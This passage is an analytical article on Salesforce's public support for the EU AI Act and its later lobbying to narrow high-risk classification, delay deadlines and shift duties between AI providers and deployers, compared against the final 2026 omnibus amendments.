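# Salesforce's positions on the EU AI Act and risk-based AI regulation

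## The AI Act and Salesforce's public support for it, 2021 to 2024

Salesforce is an American company that sells businesses cloud software for sales, marketing and customer service. Much of that software now includes artificial intelligence, and because Salesforce sells it in Europe, the company falls under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Salesforce publicly backed the Act while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it, and applauded when it passed. Since 2025 the company has also pressed governments to narrow some parts of the law and postpone others.

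### What the Act requires, and of whom

The Act follows an approach usually called risk-based regulation, in which the strictness of the rules depends on the harm a use of AI could do rather than on the technology itself. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. Legislators added it through the AI omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act and postponed some of its deadlines.

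Most of the Act's obligations apply to the next level down, high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of official explanations, describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. It may be a safety component of a product that EU product law already covers, or be such a product itself, as with AI-based medical software. Or its maker may intend it for one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas. The second route matters far more for a seller of business software, since Annex III includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and judging a person's creditworthiness.

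Below the high-risk level, the Act sets transparency duties for certain systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, so that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine or its output. It imposes no additional duties on all other AI systems, which the Commission estimates are the majority.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. These follow the risk-based approach less closely, because they apply to a model however people later use it. The model's maker must document it, give certain technical information to firms that build on it, keep a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation) poses "systemic risk". The maker of such a model must also evaluate it, mitigate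 the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

The Act also divides duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the European Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider and a bank that screens applicants with it is the deployer. If the system is high-risk, the provider has the heavier duties. Before selling the tool, it must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also register the system in an EU database, and it stays responsible for compliance throughout the system's life. The bank must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, assign a competent person to oversee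 it and make sure that any data it enters are relevant and representative. It must also tell its workers when it uses such a system in the workplace, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

### Where Salesforce fits

Most of Salesforce's AI features carry the name Einstein, including earlier generative products such as Einstein GPT and AI Cloud, which the company folded into it. Customers use Salesforce's Agentforce platform to build and run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling a service request with little step-by-step direction. These products use language models, some of them Salesforce's own and some from other firms.

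Salesforce is a provider under the AI Act because it develops AI systems and sells them under its own name. A retailer that uses an Agentforce agent to answer its shoppers is a deployer. If the agent runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company is responsible for the model and must give Salesforce the technical information it needs to build on it. The rules for general-purpose models can also apply to Salesforce when the model is its own.

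This division is harder to apply when the seller doesn't know what the software will be used for. Business software is designed to be adaptable, and Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure published by the OECD, says that business customers "can tailor and use AI systems in various contexts". It concludes that developers should assess the harms they can reasonably foresee. But the same agent-building tool can help one customer track parcels and another rank job applicants, and only the ranking is an Annex III use. Much of what Salesforce has wanted from the law concerns this problem.

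### Before 2023: meetings, but no published position

Salesforce was discussing AI rules with the Commission before a draft of the Act existed. LobbyFacts' *Salesforce Inc*, which reproduces the company's entry in the EU's register of lobbyists, lists a meeting with a member of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's private office on 20 February 2020, the day after the Commission published its White Paper on AI. AI regulation was one of the subjects. After the proposal came out, the Act was on the agenda when Salesforce met von der Leyen's office again on 26 April 2022 and the office of Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, on 7 June 2022. The Act was the only subject of another meeting with Vestager's office on 22 June 2023.

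The Commission publishes little about such meetings beyond their subject, so what Salesforce asked for in them is unknown. For those years, it also published only meetings with commissioners, their offices and directors-general, so the records omit any contact with the lower-ranking officials who handled the drafting.

The Commission took public feedback on its proposal until 6 August 2021 and received 304 responses, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. A search found no response from Salesforce, and the sources consulted do not include the company's detailed position in 2020 and 2021.

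### Support while the text was still open

Salesforce made its clearest early statement in "Salesforce Supports AI Regulation Advancing Digital Trust and Innovation" (Salesforce, 2023), a post of 12 July by Eric Loeb, its executive vice president for government affairs. The European Parliament had adopted its version of the Act the month before and still had to negotiate with the member states. Loeb welcomed the progress and "strongly" recommended that the final text keep the risk-based approach.

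Loeb argued that one rule for all AI would slow adoption and hurt competition. In the post's example, a small team building a chatbot that teaches college students to cook should face fewer guardrails than a healthcare provider using AI to help diagnose patients. Loeb then offered lawmakers seven concepts. Some are uncontroversial, such as protecting privacy and writing rules that can outlast a particular technology. Others are more specific, including that rules should depend on who controls what. Developers of generative AI should answer for how they train a model and on what data, while those who deploy it should set the rules for its use, since they decide how to use it. Loeb also wanted people to know when they are talking to a machine and to be able to understand why it recommended something. Loeb accepted impact assessments as one way to ensure accountability for high-risk systems,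 and allowed that licences or notifications "can serve a useful role" if they too were risk-based and did not shut out competitors. Loeb also thought regulators should check whether an existing law already dealt with a problem before writing a new one.

Two months later Loeb spoke in San Francisco at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. Tech Monitor, whose travel and accommodation Salesforce paid for, reported that Loeb commended the EU's leadership on "a risk-based framework which differentiates the high risks from the low risks". Siemens and Airbus, by contrast, had criticised the draft as too prescriptive. Loeb thought it was good that the Act would keep developing along with the technology. Loeb considered a single global set of rules a "tall order" and expected voluntary commitments, like the White House safety pledge that Salesforce had signed that week, to eventually lead to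 regulation.

The company also did not argue that voluntary commitments were enough. In the same month, Sarwar Khan, Salesforce's director of government affairs for the UK and Ireland, wrote in *AI Regulation*, a guest post for the British trade body techUK, that "we cannot expect all companies to voluntarily follow ethical guidelines" (Khan, 2023). He was writing for a British audience, but the remark fits what Loeb was saying about Europe.

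These 2023 statements are better evidence of support than the warmer ones that followed. In July and September the law could still have changed substantially, and a company that disliked it had good reason to say so, as Siemens and Airbus did. Negotiators settled the substance in December 2023, before Salesforce spoke again.

### Applause in 2024

Salesforce (2024) updated a single post at each stage of the Act's passage. The first entry, on 13 February, marked the vote of the Parliament's committees. In it, Loeb commended policymakers for "working with care toward nuanced approaches" and said that risk-based frameworks should address the whole value chain, from the maker of a model to the business that uses it.

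The entry of 13 March, the day the full Parliament endorsed the Act, is the most detailed. The company wrote that it had been advocating guardrails in line with the Act, and picked out six features:

- risk-based regulation that distinguishes between contexts and uses of AI
- transparency obligations, together with an allocation of responsibilities along the value chain
- alignment with privacy law, including added rules on data accuracy and the detection of bias
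- regulatory sandboxes, in which smaller businesses can try out AI under a regulator's eye
- harmonised implementation, with a new EU AI Office to oversee enforcement and contribute to standards
- a definition of AI taken, with slight changes, from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries whose definition other governments also use

Most of these had an earlier version in Loeb's seven concepts of the previous July, but the meaning of harmonisation changed. In 2023 Loeb used it to ask that new rules not repeat old ones, while in 2024 Salesforce used it to praise having one office oversee enforcement across Europe. The 2024 list omitted the concern about duplication, which the company raised again in its later requests for amendments.

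Salesforce said little about the parts of the Act that could cost a company like it real money. It mentioned the rules for general-purpose models only in a note on the timetable, and it did not comment on which uses belong in Annex III or on the conformity assessments and registration required of providers of high-risk systems. It praised the law's structure and aims, which does not mean it agreed with every obligation. Still, it applauded the EU institutions for "taking leadership in this domain", which is more than many of its peers were willing to write.

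The last entry, dated 12 July, marked the Act's publication in the EU's Official Journal. In it, Salesforce described itself in legal terms as "a provider of AI systems in the EU" and promised to work with policymakers as they put the law into effect.

### The AI Pact

On 25 September 2024 Salesforce joined the EU AI Pact, in which companies promise to start preparing for the Act before they have to. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) announced the first group of more than a hundred companies, and the number has since passed 230. According to Capacity's *Tech giants join 100+ companies signing voluntary EU AI Pact* (2024), Loeb was "proud to sign" and said Salesforce would ensure its systems met the highest standards of trust, transparency and accountability.

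Signatories take on modest commitments. They make three core pledges: to adopt a strategy for governing AI and work towards compliance, to identify which of their systems are likely to count as high-risk, and to teach their staff about AI. More than half made further pledges, such as on human oversight or labelling deepfakes. The European Commission's list of signatories gives only names, so it does not show whether Salesforce made any further pledges. The Commission states on the same page that the pledges "are not legally binding".

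The second of the three commitments is the most demanding for a software company, because to map its high-risk systems Salesforce has to judge how far its customers' uses make its own products high-risk. Signing the Pact is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the law. Airbus also signed, a year after criticising the draft, as did SAP, the German software company, which Capacity named among several firms that had recently called for changes to the rules on data. Meta did not sign. Signing put Salesforce among the companies that meant to comply, a group that included most large technology firms.

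### What the trade associations wanted

Companies also lobby through trade associations, and Salesforce's were much more critical of the draft than Loeb was. The company's entry in the EU register names three: BSA, which represents makers of business software, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU). BSA's chief executive also listed Salesforce as a member in testimony to the US Congress in October 2023 (Espinel, 2023).

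The dispute was mostly about general-purpose AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with specific uses of AI, but during 2022 the member states and the Parliament considered extending high-risk obligations to general-purpose systems with no particular use. On 27 September 2022, BSA led ten associations in urging the EU to reject this (BSA, 2022). They argued that it would overturn the risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI", and damage open-source development. On this view, the developer of a general tool cannot assess the risks of uses it does not know about. One reply is that the customer often cannot assess them either, because it did not build the tool and cannot inspect it.

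In response, BSA called for a clearer division of labour. *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* (Morrison, 2022) quotes BSA's policy director, Matteo Quattrocchi, who wanted each obligation to go to whichever firm was "best placed to mitigate challenges and concerns". Fourteen associations, including BSA and ITI, went further in an undated *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*, addressed to the Parliament while it was working out its position. They asked for freedom to divide responsibilities by contract, an Annex III limited to "truly high-risk" uses and a definition of AI in line with the OECD's work.

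By autumn 2023, keeping general-purpose AI out of the Act altogether was no longer realistic, and the associations changed their request. In the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), dated 29 September, fifteen of them asked lawmakers to focus on general-purpose systems and foundation models (the large models on which others build) only when used for high-risk applications. They also wanted developers to be able to forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for what third parties did. BSA, ITI and AmCham EU all signed. Two months later, six associations, including BSA and ITI, issued a second *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). They opposed new copyright requirements and objected to singling out models as "highly capable" or "high impact" by criteria with no clear link to risk. They also asked for a formal mechanism for foundation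 model makers to share information about capabilities and limits with deployers.

The outcome was mixed for them. The Act includes rules for general-purpose models, among them a copyright duty and a threshold based on computing power, the kind of technical measure they had warned about. It also requires model makers to give information to the companies that build on their models. Lawmakers adopted the OECD's definition of AI, which Salesforce then listed among the Act's merits.

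None of these texts is Salesforce's own. Only associations, not individual companies, signed the three joint statements from the Parliament's drafting stage onwards, and ten associations issued the 2022 statement. Salesforce's *U.S. Political Engagement Report* (2026) cautions that the company does not always support all the public positions of the associations it joins. BSA's members in 2023 also included Microsoft, IBM, SAP and a Siemens software subsidiary, whose interests in the model rules may have differed from Salesforce's.

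Still, the overlap is considerable. Loeb's division between those who train a model and those who decide how to use it is close to Quattrocchi's. Both sides used the phrase "risk-based", but they judged the same draft differently. In mid-September 2023 Loeb praised the EU for its risk-based framework, and about two weeks later three associations to which Salesforce belonged warned that lawmakers were departing from it. The two statements can be reconciled, since Loeb had asked in July for the final text to keep the approach, which suggests some worry that it might not. There may have been a real difference on general-purpose models. Loeb wanted developers of generative AI to be accountable for training and data, which is in tension with BSA's 2022 request to leave such models out of the Act, though Loeb did not say that the Act should hold them accountable.

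### The scale of the lobbying

According to LobbyFacts, Salesforce declared lobbying costs of between €500,000 and €599,999 in the EU register for the financial year from February 2023 to January 2024, which covers the final negotiations. It named four lobbyists, each spending a tenth of their working time on the job. Much of the work evidently went to outside firms, since the consultancy Forward Global received at least €200,000 and AK Public Affairs at least €100,000. The declared total covers every EU file that Salesforce followed, from the Digital Services Act to the European Green Deal, and the register does not list the AI Act's share separately.

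Salesforce's German subsidiary also files in Germany's own lobbying register. Its entry as of 30 July 2026, the Bundestag's *Salesforce.com Germany GmbH* (2026), lists lobbying spending of between €330,001 and €340,000 for February 2025 to January 2026, after the Act's adoption, and 0.28 of a full-time post. The entry covers four legislative subjects, including risk-based AI regulation and the simplification of EU digital law, under which the company filed its later requests to amend the Act. Because the two sums concern different years and different governments, they do not show whether Salesforce's lobbying grew or shrank.

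It is unclear whether Loeb, whose name is on most of the statements of support, is still in the post. Salesforce's media page *Eric H. Loeb* (2025) gave the same title in May 2025. The German entry of July 2026 names three people who lobby for the company, including Kendall Collins but not Loeb. According to Salesforce's undated profile *Kendall Collins*, Collins runs the company's business with governments and also oversees its government affairs work.

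## Which systems count as high risk, and when the rules apply

When Salesforce applauded the Act in March 2024, it did not comment on which uses belong in Annex III. Two months later the company published a test of its own. In Salesforce's *Shaping the Future* (2024), a white paper on AI for businesses, it recommended that lawmakers define high-risk AI narrowly and take five considerations into account:

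- physical danger, for example where AI helps run energy, transport or water infrastructure
- economic impact, including "automated determinations of eligibility" for credit, jobs, education or public assistance
- government decisions in areas such as policing, criminal justice, migration and asylum
- effects on democracy and the rule of law, such as disinformation at scale
- violations of internationally recognised human rights

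Much of Salesforce's list is already in Annex III, whose eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Salesforce left out biometrics and added human rights violations. Such violations are an outcome rather than a use, so a company would struggle to check for them before selling a product.

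The most important difference for Salesforce's customers is that Annex III covers recruitment and credit tools whether or not an employee approves the result, while the white paper mentions only automated decisions. In 2025 Salesforce asked the EU to write the distinction between automated and employee-approved decisions into the law.

### Is business AI lower risk than consumer AI?

Most of the white paper is about another distinction, between AI for businesses and AI for consumers. Salesforce argued that consumer AI is more prone to misuse because people can ask it for almost anything, including a copy of a real person's voice. It wrote that business AI usually does a specific job in a more closed environment and draws on curated data, which makes it more accurate. Customers in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare demand strong privacy and security from the start. They can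 also negotiate contracts that set out each side's obligations, while consumers have to accept standard terms.

Zahra Bahrololoumi, Salesforce's chief executive for the UK and Ireland, made a similar case to CNBC in October 2024. According to Newsio's repost of the CNBC article, *Salesforce's UK chief urges government not to regulate all AI companies*, she asked for "targeted, proportional, and tailored legislation" and said that companies selling to consumers and companies selling to businesses have different roles. She said that with consumer models such as ChatGPT, "you don't know what it's using" as training data. But she also said that Microsoft's Copilot, which Microsoft markets to businesses, carries heightened security risks. If she is right, selling to businesses does not by itself make a product safe.

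Bola Rotibi, an analyst at CCS Insight, told CNBC that concerns about consent, privacy and transparency apply "no matter if it is consumer or enterprise", since the same data protection law governs both. But Rotibi expected regulators to have more confidence in suppliers like Salesforce, which know what large organisations need.

Salesforce's reasons are good, but they mostly concern the customer. A bank can negotiate over how Salesforce handles its data and can audit what the software produces. A person the bank turns down for a loan has no contract with Salesforce and may not know the software exists, and the same is true of job applicants. Annex III is meant to protect these people, who are likely to encounter AI that affects their income through business software. The white paper's criteria include credit and employment, so Salesforce evidently accepts that some business AI is high-risk.

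The white paper's descriptions of business AI are also in some tension. Salesforce described business AI as specific to a use when comparing it with consumer AI. But later, when discussing how to divide responsibility, it wrote that developers often build "general customizable AI tools" and that the customer decides how to use them. The more general a tool is, the harder it is for its maker to argue that it does only one safe job.

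### How Annex III and the exemption work

A system is high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. The eight areas are broad, but the uses listed within them are specific. The employment uses include screening applicants, targeting job advertisements, and managing workers, for example by monitoring performance or deciding on promotions and dismissals. The credit entry covers assessments of people, so it excludes a tool that assesses only companies' accounts.

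The provider defines a system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), that purpose depends on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation as well as the contract. If a provider presents a system as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Prohibiting a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but this reading matters a great deal for Agentforce because the platform can be adapted to many tasks.

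A system with a listed use is high-risk unless its provider can rely on Article 6(3). To do so, the provider must show that the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
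- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

A system that meets one of these conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work or their financial situation. Much recruitment and credit software does this.

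The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before selling the system, show that documentation to the authorities on request and register the system in the EU database. Software that only puts CVs into a standard format could qualify. Splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules would not exempt it, because the European Commission would assess the modules together. The draft guidelines apply the same principle to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

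### Salesforce's proposal on human review

In its *Call for Evidence* (2025), a response dated 14 October to a Commission consultation on simplifying EU digital law, Salesforce argued that Annex III is too broad. It gave the example of recruitment, where it said employers have used AI for years to match and filter CVs. Salesforce considered these administrative tasks and argued that they should not automatically be high-risk "as long as a human is in the loop" for the final decision to hire or dismiss someone. It asked the Commission to consider changing the employment entry and to review and simplify the rest of Annex III. Salesforce sent the paper to the German Chancellery on 17 October, according to *Digitalregulierung der EU innovationsfreundlicher ausgestalten* (2025), an entry in Germany's lobbying register (Lobbyregister).

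The company also proposed new wording for Article 6(3), under which a system would not be high-risk if it posed no significant risk, including "by ensuring meaningful human intervention or review". Salesforce quoted only the amended opening sentence and did not mention the article's four conditions or its rule on profiling. Unless human review overrode those provisions, the amendment would not achieve what Salesforce wanted. It would do little for recruitment software, for example, because a tool that profiles applicants would still be high-risk.

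Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job. An AI agent scores and ranks their CVs, and a recruiter reads the top 100, interviews some and hires one.

The agent is high-risk under the Act because its purpose is to filter job applications and evaluate candidates, both of which are listed in Annex III. Its ranking determines whom the recruiter assesses, so it does more than prepare for that assessment. Even if it were only preparatory, the agent would not qualify for the exemption because it profiles applicants. Its provider would therefore have the full set of high-risk duties.

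Under Salesforce's wording, as the company seems to intend it, the agent would probably not be high-risk. A person makes the hiring decision after reading 100 CVs, and the review may well be meaningful for those 100 applicants. The other 1,900 (95%) are rejected without anyone looking at their applications. If the agent wrongly ranks a strong candidate 101st, reading the top 100 CVs more carefully won't help the recruiter notice. A stricter reading of "meaningful" might require the recruiter to check a sample of the rejected applications too, but Salesforce did not define the word, and its emphasis on the "ultimate" decision suggests a looser reading.

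Article 14 of the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Salesforce would instead let human review take a system out of the high-risk category, which would also remove the duties that help a reviewer do the job properly. For example, a recruiter can judge a ranking better if the provider has tested the tool and documented its limits.

The proposal also depends on reviewers correcting the software when it is wrong. They may fail to do so because of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency. Salesforce cited no research on how recruiters treat AI rankings when it argued for its amendment. Without such evidence, the presence of a reviewer is a weak reason to drop the other safeguards.

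Salesforce argued more persuasively that the existing exemption is burdensome even for harmless tools, because providers must document and register them. It also argued that broad categories create legal uncertainty and could over-regulate low-risk software. EU lawmakers later conceded part of the point about burden, writing in the omnibus that late standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. But Salesforce's wording might increase legal uncertainty. Companies and regulators would have to argue over what counts as meaningful review for each customer, and a provider often cannot know in advance how carefully a customer's staff will check the results. The profiling rule is blunt, but it depends on what the system does, which the provider knows.

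Salesforce had called the Commission's forthcoming guidelines an "excellent opportunity" to narrow the high-risk category, but the draft went against the company's position. The Commission wrote that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system whose purpose is listed in Annex III. Human involvement can help a provider show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but adding a human reviewer is not enough for an exemption. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, advised employers that tools that materially influence employment decisions may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* also noted that the Commission reads the employment category broadly.

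### What Salesforce asked for in the omnibus, and what it got

By April 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were negotiating the final text of the AI omnibus. On 22 April, Salesforce sent Germany's digital ministry a second paper, *Recommendations for Trilogues Negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI*. In it, Salesforce dropped the amendment on human review and concentrated on deadlines and paperwork. It also opposed a change to Article 25, which governs what companies in the supply chain owe one another.

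The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The omnibus was published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would otherwise have started. The table compares the regulation with Salesforce's requests in both papers, except those on Article 25 and monitoring.

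| Salesforce's request | Date of request | Outcome in the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow Annex III, starting with employment | October 2025 | No change to Annex III |
| Exempt systems with meaningful human review | October 2025 | No change to Article 6(3) |
| Accept ISO 42001 as evidence of compliance | October 2025 | Not included |
| Make member states recognise each other's approvals | October 2025 | Not included, though the EU's AI Office gains sole supervision of some systems |
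| Fix December 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems | April 2026 | Granted: 2 December 2027 |
| End registration of exempted systems | April 2026 | Refused, but the form is shorter |
| Allow 12 months' grace for marking AI-generated content | April 2026 | Four months, until 2 December 2026 |
| Extend that grace period to new systems | April 2026 | Refused |

Salesforce asked for a fixed start date for the Annex III duties. This was the only request it won outright, but both the Parliament and the Council already supported it, so it is poor evidence of the company's influence. The Commission had proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Lawmakers fixed the start at that latest date. Salesforce argued that companies needed certainty because it did not expect the technical standards before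 the end of 2026, and lawmakers gave much the same reason. Applicants and borrowers must wait 16 months longer for the protections than they would have under the original law.

A high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For business software that changes frequently, whether the rules apply will depend on what counts as a significant change. The Commission is preparing for the new date. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission was seeking comments on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of Annex III systems must carry out.

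Salesforce supported the Commission's original proposal to stop requiring providers to register exempt systems in the EU database, while still requiring them to document why a system was exempt. The company argued that systems outside the high-risk category should not be subject to that category's paperwork, and it also mentioned security risks. If lawmakers kept the registration requirement, Salesforce wanted them to simplify it "radically", beyond what the Council had suggested.

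Lawmakers kept the registration requirement and simplified it only as far as the Council had suggested. In the European Union's final text, they called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". A regulator can ask for a provider's reasoning only if it knows that the system exists, and the provider has an interest in concluding that its own product is exempt. Registration would have mattered even more if Salesforce had won its amendment on human review, because makers of recruitment tools could then have decided for themselves that their products were not high risk. Without registration, those tools could also have disappeared from the public database. Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system, so the public can see which condition a company relies on but not why it thinks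 the condition applies.

In an open letter that Uuk summarised, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the Act's most demanding duties for the most powerful AI models depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. The exemption under Article 6(3) has the same weakness, because it also relies on self-assessment. Salesforce's position that registration rules should be proportionate to the risk is reasonable for a tool that really is low-risk, but it doesn't help a regulator find tools whose makers have misjudged the risk.

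Salesforce had the least success with its requests on marking AI-generated content. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. The Commission and the Council had proposed giving existing systems until February 2027, and the Parliament until November 2026. Salesforce asked for a full year, for new products as well as existing ones. It pointed out that a code of practice with the technical details was not due until summer 2026 and that companies would need months to apply it. It also warned that immediate compliance for new systems would be "technically unfeasible" and could delay their launch in Europe. Lawmakers gave existing systems until 2 December 2026, which has now passed, and gave no extra time to systems launched from 2 August 2026 onwards.

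Because European standards were delayed, Salesforce also asked the EU to accept ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, as a way of showing compliance. However, ISO 42001 concerns an organisation's processes, while the Act sets requirements for each high-risk system. At a panel that Fortune reported on in May 2025, Navrina Singh, the chief executive of the AI governance company Credo AI, doubted that the standard was sufficient, because it could not show what was happening "within the use-case context". Credo AI sells software for that kind of oversight, so Singh has a commercial interest in the question, but her objection is sound because a well-run company can still sell a biased ranking tool. Lawmakers instead postponed the duties, which made a stopgap less urgent.

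Salesforce also asked for mutual recognition, to address the risk that the 27 member states might enforce the Act differently. It wanted every national authority to accept a system that another member state had approved or certified. Recruitment and credit tools would often have no certificate to recognise, because providers currently assess their own Annex III systems, except for biometric systems, which can involve an outside assessor. A rule that stopped one country from challenging a tool that another had cleared would be more useful to Salesforce, but it would also make the most lenient regulator's decision binding on the others.

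The omnibus goes some way towards more consistent enforcement by other means, making the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on. The AI Office would generally supervise an Agentforce agent running on Salesforce's own general-purpose model, while national authorities would still supervise the same agent if it ran on another company's model.

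## Who should carry which duty: developers, deployers and distributors

Classing a system as high-risk determines how strict the rules are, but not which company has to test the system, document it and monitor it in use. Salesforce argues that each company should be responsible for what it knows and controls. *Shaping the Future*, its May 2024 white paper, sets out the roles, and a later paper on AI agents develops the argument. Salesforce emailed both papers to contacts in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, in April 2025 (Salesforce, 2025).

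The 2024 paper has three roles:

- Developers "design, code, or produce AI systems".
- Deployers use or modify an AI system under their own authority.
- Distributors build an AI system into another product "without substantial or intentional modification", and are neither its developer nor its deployer.

A company can have more than one of these roles, as Salesforce does. Salesforce argued that generative AI had created the need for a distributor category. It worried that broad definitions would give companies duties they might not be able to fulfil. For instance, a firm that only passes on someone else's model may know little about the data used to build it.

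Under Salesforce's proposal, developers would give deployers and distributors a guide to the system's proper use and documents such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose and limitations. Distributors would explain how long they keep data, how they minimise it and how they audit their handling of it. All three would publish a policy on keeping and deleting data and tell users what they do with the data.

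Deployers would carry most of the remaining duties. They would assess the model, set clear terms of use and tell end-users how to use the system properly. In high-risk situations, they would make sure a person makes the final decision. A deployer that uses AI to make high-risk evaluations of people would have to notify them and publish the model's "decision-making framework". It would also have to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

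This is a long list for an employer or a bank, and some of it is hard to do without the developer's help. An employer can't publish how a model reaches its decisions unless the developer explains it, and a model card may not include that explanation.

### The paper on AI agents

Salesforce's second paper, *The Next Frontier in Enterprise AI*, addresses part of this problem. Because several companies may supply the parts of one agent, Salesforce asked lawmakers to assign responsibilities according to "the amount of information and level of control" each has. The maker of the language model would describe the model and explain how it makes decisions. The platform provider would recommend and evaluate responsible configurations. The customer would control how the agent uses the customer's data and the context in which it works.

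That division is better than the 2024 one. It moves the job of explaining the model to the company that built it, and it gives the platform provider, Salesforce's own role, a more substantial duty than writing documentation. Salesforce was cautious about that duty, writing only that the platform provider "may be best positioned" to carry it out.

Salesforce gave each company a part to look after but did not say who should test the finished agent. This is a weakness because an agent's behaviour also depends on how its parts work together. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) notes that several agents and models can interact to produce behaviour that none of them shows alone, so someone has to analyse the whole system. If the agent is high-risk, the Act makes the provider responsible for testing it.

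Salesforce addressed both papers to governments in general, so its argument covers American rules too. The agents paper pairs the European terms "data controllers" and "data processors" with "businesses" and "service providers", the terms used in American privacy laws. Neither paper discusses a particular US bill. In November 2023, Salesforce also responded to a White House executive order on AI with a post on seven ways to deepen trust in the technology.

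### Where the Act differs

The table sets Salesforce's proposals beside the Act.

| Question | Salesforce's papers | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the system? | The developer, who designs, codes or produces it | The provider, who develops it or has it developed and offers it under its own name |
| What is a customer that modifies the system? | A deployer | A provider, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or turns another system into one |
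| What is a distributor? | A company that builds someone else's AI into a product without changing it much | A company, other than the provider or importer, that makes a system available in the EU |
| Who assesses a high-risk system? | The deployer assesses the model | The provider assesses the system before selling it, and some deployers assess its effect on fundamental rights |
| Who takes the final decision in high-risk uses? | A person, whom the deployer must put in charge | The Act requires human oversight, but not generally a human decision in each case |
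| Who tells people they are dealing with AI? | The deployer | The provider must design the system so that people are told |

Salesforce asked for more than the Act requires on human decisions, but its scheme moves work from the seller to the customer on most other points.

The word "distributor" matters most for Salesforce itself. In the Act it means something like a reseller. If Salesforce sells a customer-service agent under its own name that runs on another company's model, it could call itself the distributor of that model under its own scheme, with duties that mostly concern data, but the Act treats it as the provider of the agent. It is doubtful that Agentforce even meets Salesforce's definition of light integration. Salesforce says its "Atlas Reasoning Engine" refines the user's query, retrieves data and plans what the agent will do, which is much more than passing on a model.

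Article 50(1) of the Act requires that people be told they are dealing with AI when a system is meant to interact with them directly, whether or not it is high-risk. Salesforce had a reason to give this duty to deployers, since the retailer runs the chat window and may give the agent a human name and a chatty manner. But if Salesforce builds the notice into the product, it reaches the shoppers of every retailer that uses it, including retailers that wouldn't have thought to add one. There is a case for giving both companies a duty. In the agents paper, Salesforce still wanted the law to require disclosure but no longer said who should make it.

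### When a customer builds a hiring tool

If the employer with 2,000 applicants built the ranking agent itself on a general platform such as Agentforce, who counts as the provider depends first on how Salesforce presented the platform. If Salesforce promoted the platform for general use without consistently excluding hiring, Salesforce would be the provider of a high-risk system from the start under the Commission's draft guidelines. The employer would be a deployer, unless it put its own name on the system or substantially modified it.

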